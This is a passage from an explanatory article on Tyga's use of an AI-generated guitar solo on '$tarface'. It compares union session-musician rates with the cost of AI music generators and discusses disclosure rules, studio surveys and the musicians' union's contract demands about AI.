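Canfield also explains why the industry treats generated performances differently from AI songwriting. Software can look for traces of a generated performance, but a chord progression or verse contains no such traces, so nobody can test whether a person or a program wrote it. A rule against AI songwriting would therefore mostly punish people who admitted to it.

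That is a good reason not to ban AI songwriting, but a weaker reason not to ask about it. ARIA already relies on declarations about recordings, and detectors can miss a generated part that someone has edited or replayed. Apple was asking about AI in compositions four months before the industry announced labels that left compositions out. A false answer about a lyric would be harder to catch than one about a lead vocal, but a co-writer might reveal it, or the prompts might come out in a lawsuit.

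A case in Sweden shows how the two questions get mixed up. In January, IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had made it through a "human-driven creative process." That reply defended the writing, while the AI labels announced six months later would have drawn attention to the vocal and the instruments.

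It is unclear whether ARIA requires humans to have written the song. PBS quotes ARIA as requiring this, but the definitions ARIA borrowed from the July labels don't cover composition. ARIA's code refers only to "creative elements," which could include the tune and lyrics or just the performance.

ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters in the United States and Canada, accept partly AI-generated works but tell members not to register wholly AI-generated ones. Tyga's songs would qualify if he wrote the lyrics and tunes, even if AI generated every note of the guitar solos.

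## What it means for musicians who are paid to play

Tyga used AI because he needed a guitar solo "done ASAP." Before AI music generators, a producer with no guitarist on hand would usually have called a session musician, who plays on other people's records for a fee. Keyboard players also do session work, so the synthesizer parts on *$tarface* could have been paid jobs too.

### What a guitar solo costs

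The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union in the United States and Canada, sets minimum pay for recording sessions. The AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026) gives the basic rate for three hours as $488.29. A musician who plays alone gets double, which would normally apply to a guitarist adding a solo to a nearly finished song. The employer also pays 14.09% of the wages into a pension fund and $30 toward health care, bringing the guitarist's session to $1,144.18 before studio costs.

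One session can cover added parts for up to four songs, which works out to about $286 a song if it covers all four. If the guitarist records a second line in harmony with the first, as was common in 1980s rock, the union treats it as another musician's work, which adds about $582 with benefits.

These rates were due to run out on 31 July 2026, the day *$tarface* was released, but they stay in force until the union and the labels agree on new ones. Talks were due to resume on 3 November and don't appear to have produced a deal yet.

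Many sessions cost less. If a ten-song album has a total budget of $82,500 or less, the label can ask the union in advance for a rate of $274.32. The solo would then cost about $343 with benefits, assuming the guitarist didn't get double pay. Union rates apply only if the employer has signed the union's agreement, and it is unclear whether Tyga's label or Empire has.

Players outside the union can set their own rates. In an article promoting its subscriptions, Suno estimates that hiring a session musician, singer or producer costs $50 to $300 or more per part. Suno has an incentive to make the alternatives look expensive, so players who charge $50 are probably not hard to find.

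A producer can also avoid hiring anyone. Some play guitar well enough themselves, and others use a sample library, a collection of recorded notes and phrases that they can arrange into a new part. Suno says that sample packs, software instruments and other add-ons can cost more than $1,000 at the start, though a producer can then use them on any number of songs. A guitarist who records for a sample library is paid to play, but usually only once.

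Suno's cheapest plan with commercial rights, Pro, costs $10 a month and allows about 500 songs. Premier costs $30 and includes Suno Studio, so it is the fairer comparison for someone who only wants to add a solo to an existing track. Toolradar confirmed both prices on 21 November (*Suno Pricing 2026*, 2026).

| Way to get the solo | Approximate cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Union guitarist, standard rate | $1,144 | Three hours, with parts for up to four songs |
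| Union guitarist, low-budget rate | $343 | The same |
| Non-union guitarist | $50 to $300 or more | One part |
| Producer who plays | No extra fee | The producer's time |
| Samples and software instruments | Can exceed $1,000 at the start | Any number of songs |
| Suno Premier | $30 a month | About 2,000 generated songs |

One union session at the standard rate costs as much as 38 months of Suno Premier.

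### What the prices leave out

Tyga's previous album credited nineteen producers, so the $1,144 probably didn't deter him. He said he wanted the solo quickly, and a union session is slow to arrange. The employer has to sign the agreement first and find a guitarist who is free, and normally can't cancel with less than a week's notice. Work between midnight and 8 a.m. costs 50% more. A producer who wants a solo at 2 a.m. can generate a dozen before reaching a guitarist by phone. In *Craig Anderton's Open Channel*, a column for the recording magazine Mix, Anderton (2026) sees real potential for AI to speed up studio work, though he thinks it fails at "the big picture."

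A guitarist brought in to play a solo may also improve the song. Before Eddie Van Halen played his solo on "Beat It," by Michael Jackson, one of the artists Tyga named as an influence, he had the engineer rearrange the section he was going to play over. The solo became one of the best known of the 1980s. Van Halen took no fee, but few producers can count on a favor like that.

A union player can also earn more than the session fee. If another artist samples the recording, the label usually pays $400 into a fund for musicians the first time and $250 each time after that. If Tyga performed the song over a backing track that included the guitarist's solo, without the guitarist on stage, the guitarist would get $170 a show, or $3,400 for a 20-show tour, plus pension payments. Sales and streams bring further payments into union funds. A generated solo costs nothing beyond the subscription, which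 saves the producer money but leaves the player without this income.

The union's agreement defines musicians to include "anyone who causes a computer" or synthesizer to produce music. The union presumably meant people who program synthesizers and drum machines, but the definition also fits somebody who types a prompt into Suno. On a union record, whoever generated Tyga's guitar solo might have had a claim to a session fee for it.

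### How common AI is in the studio

Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy and still works as a songwriter and producer, is the person most often quoted on this. "I've seen AI in every studio, in every session," he said, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Harvey Mason jr. on AI, Grammy eligibility*. Stereogum reports him saying that every songwriter and producer he knows uses it somehow. He also suspects that some Grammy entrants aren't open about using it.

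AI Directory's *Recording Academy says AI is now common in music making*, which summarizes Mason's interview with The Verge, lists several uses: suggesting chords, building drum loops, drafting lyrics that fit a rhyme pattern, and making background vocals and demo vocals, the rough versions songwriters use to pitch a song. At the other extreme, he told Billboard in remarks reprinted by The Music, people type in some lyrics or "how they feel when they wake up" and get a whole track.

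Some of these uses replace work that people used to do for money. Songwriters often hire singers to record demos, and a drum loop can take the place of a drummer. Other uses probably didn't take paid work from anyone, since few songwriters would have paid someone to suggest the next chord.

Mason is a good witness to what happens in professional pop and R&B sessions, and he isn't selling an AI program. But he sees only the sessions he attends, and "some form of AI" could mean a tool that removes hiss from a vocal. His account also doesn't show how many AI-generated parts end up on finished records. A producer might generate a guitar solo to try out an idea and then hire a guitarist to play something better.

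A survey could in principle answer that, but companies that sell AI tools are behind some of the best-known surveys. In October 2025 LANDR, which sells automated mastering, published a survey of more than 1,200 music makers in which 87% said they had used AI in at least one part of their work. LANDR benefits if AI use looks normal, and its sample may have leaned toward people who already use such software. According to *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026), the recording magazine Sound On Sound apparently worked on its own survey of music professionals with Sonarworks, an audio company that recently launched a virtual vocalist.

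Even if the sample were perfect, the 87% would be of little use for judging how AI affects guitarists, because it counts someone who used AI once to master a song the same as someone who generates every instrument. Automated mixing and mastering may take work from engineers, and stem separation was mostly close to impossible before, but neither replaces a player. At a summit at Berklee College of Music in Boston in June, the music lawyer Elizabeth Moody complained that the public often lumps together production plugins, programs that write songs, and voice cloning (ArtistDirect, *Berklees AI Music Summit Sparks Debate Over AIs Role*, 2026).

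A more useful survey would ask producers whether the last song they released contained a generated instrumental part and, if so, what they would have done without the generator. Tyga hasn't said what he would have done without one.

### Whether players have lost work

There is little public evidence that session musicians have lost income to AI, partly because lost work is hard to count. Union session forms list the date, label, song titles and each player's pay, but there are no forms for sessions that producers decided not to book.

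The union could still learn something by comparing sessions for lone guitarists with sessions for whole bands in its files. Guitarists who add parts to existing songs should be among the first to lose work, because that is the job a generator does most easily, while a producer who wants a full band playing together has less reason to switch. If sessions for lone guitarists have fallen much faster since 2023, AI would be a plausible cause, but so would home recording and sample libraries. The files would also leave out the cheap non-union work that may be most at risk.

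The number of generated parts doesn't measure how much work musicians lose, because most of the people who make them might never have hired anyone. Suppose 1,000 producers each generate a guitar solo. If 50 of them would otherwise have paid a union guitarist the standard rate, guitarists lose 50 sessions, worth about $57,000 with benefits. If 500 would have, the loss is about $572,000.

In December 2024, CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, published a study predicting that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The study also predicted that AI music would make up about 20% of streaming revenue by then, and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks to advertisers and filmmakers.

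Streaming is so far well short of CISAC's forecast, judging by AI tracks' 1% to 3% share on Deezer and Universal's reassurance to investors. But Deezer is only one service, Universal was speaking as a record company rather than for musicians, and CISAC was mainly forecasting royalties, not session fees.

Library music is the more worrying part of the forecast for players. Suno recommends its subscriptions to marketers who need background music and to people making videos and podcasts. These customers often don't care who is playing and may need a lot of music quickly. If a generator replaces a library track, everyone who would have played on it loses work, whereas Tyga's solo replaces one guitarist at most. Session musicians could therefore lose a lot of income even if the credits of famous albums don't change.

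### What musicians are asking for

The AFM, which has more than 80,000 members, has made AI a central issue in its contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) describes a rally in Times Square on 11 March with live brass and the slogan "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" The union followed it in October with a campaign for consent, credit and compensation when AI companies use members' recordings. Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) quotes AFM president Tino Gagliardi as saying the labels can't keep profits built on human artistry while "cutting working musicians out of the equation."

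The American Federation of Musicians isn't trying to ban AI music generators, as its London counterparts once tried to ban synthesizers. "We are not here to fight technology," says its *Human Made Human Paid* campaign page. Musicians have a particular grievance this time because many of them played on the recordings used to train the programs that replace them. Duke University's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* makes a similar complaint on behalf of composers and songwriters. It compares AI with photography, which threatened portrait painters but didn't need their paintings to work.

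Even if the union won all the consent and compensation it asks for on training, that wouldn't necessarily bring back paid session work. A producer could still use a fully licensed generator to make a guitar solo in a minute. Guitarists whose recordings were in the training data would each get some share of the license fee, but nobody would get the $976.58 in wages for playing the solo. A young guitarist with no recordings in the training data would get nothing.

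Protecting session work would take a different kind of rule, such as one requiring a label to hire a player for any prominent part. The union says it wants "strict, binding guardrails to protect musician labor," which might include such a rule. Caleb Vaughn, who represents rank-and-file players in the talks, wants the contract to prohibit "the unethical use of artificial intelligence," according to AFM Local 47's *SLRA Negotiations Report*. He doesn't define "unethical," and a producer using AI in a hurry might not think the ban covered him.

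Such a rule would bind only the companies that signed it. Tyga released *$tarface* through his own label and Empire, neither of which is among the four companies in the negotiations. In the petition *We Need a Union*, Ray asks the AFM to fight for independent players and producers too, and says that the union has excluded them in the past.

### The case for generators

There is a strong argument for cheap tools, but it hardly applies to Tyga. Many people who make music can't pay $1,144, or even $50, and Suno puts the minimum for one professionally recorded song at around $300 to $500. A teenager with a laptop and no money who couldn't generate a guitar solo would realistically go without one, so no guitarist loses anything. The song may even earn enough to pay for a guitarist on the next one.

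Some established players and producers like the technology too. Rudy Sarzo, who played bass with Quiet Riot, Ozzy Osbourne and Whitesnake in the 1980s, uses AI to create new music, according to Houghton's *Quiet Riot, Ozzy bassist Rudy Sarzo on How He Uses AI* (2026). People now ask generators to imitate the sound of musicians like him. *Dr. Dre Has A Message For Artists Who Are Still Hesitant* (Real 99.3, 2026) reports that Dre has compared AI with earlier inventions such as the drum machine. Both men already have careers and names, unlike the Berklee students who protested outside the June summit, so they can more easily treat a generator as one more instrument. One of the students, Theo Wheeler, said they wanted to learn how to deal with AI's effect on their careers rather than how to use the tools.

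Others expect machines to make human playing more valuable. A British sound engineer interviewed in Hazell's (2026) *I think music made by people whose priorities are expression* predicts that music by people who care about expression will become "more characterful and less perfect." If so, a guitarist with an unmistakable style could do better than before. But much session work involves sounding like whatever the producer asks for, and guitarists who do that would be in more trouble. Tyga, for example, didn't ask for any particular player.

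Live work is harder to replace. Suno says its program is no substitute for live recording, and people who buy concert tickets generally want to see someone play. If Tyga takes *$tarface* on tour, he could hire a guitarist to perform the generated solo, which would create a job that the recording didn't. He could instead use a backing track, and with no guitarist on the record, he wouldn't owe anyone $170 a show.

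### Why Tyga's confidence is little comfort

Tyga told *TMZ Live* that he isn't worried about AI replacing him. He is probably right, because people who want to hear Tyga want his voice, his face and his history, and wouldn't accept a program in his place even if the songs were as good. He can also use AI himself and keep the money it saves.

A session guitarist usually has none of this protection. Listeners rarely know who played a solo, so they can't insist on hearing that person again. The customer is the producer, who may care only that the part fits the song and arrives on time. The guitarist competes directly with the program that saves Tyga time, so Tyga's confidence is very weak evidence about the guitarist's prospects.

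No report establishes that any musician lost a job on *$tarface*. Without AI, Tyga might have hired a guitarist, or one of his producers might have played the solo, bought it from a sample library or left it out. Somebody may even have replayed the generated parts on real instruments before the album came out. An account from a guitarist who had worked on Tyga's earlier records but wasn't hired for this one would be better evidence, but nobody has come forward.
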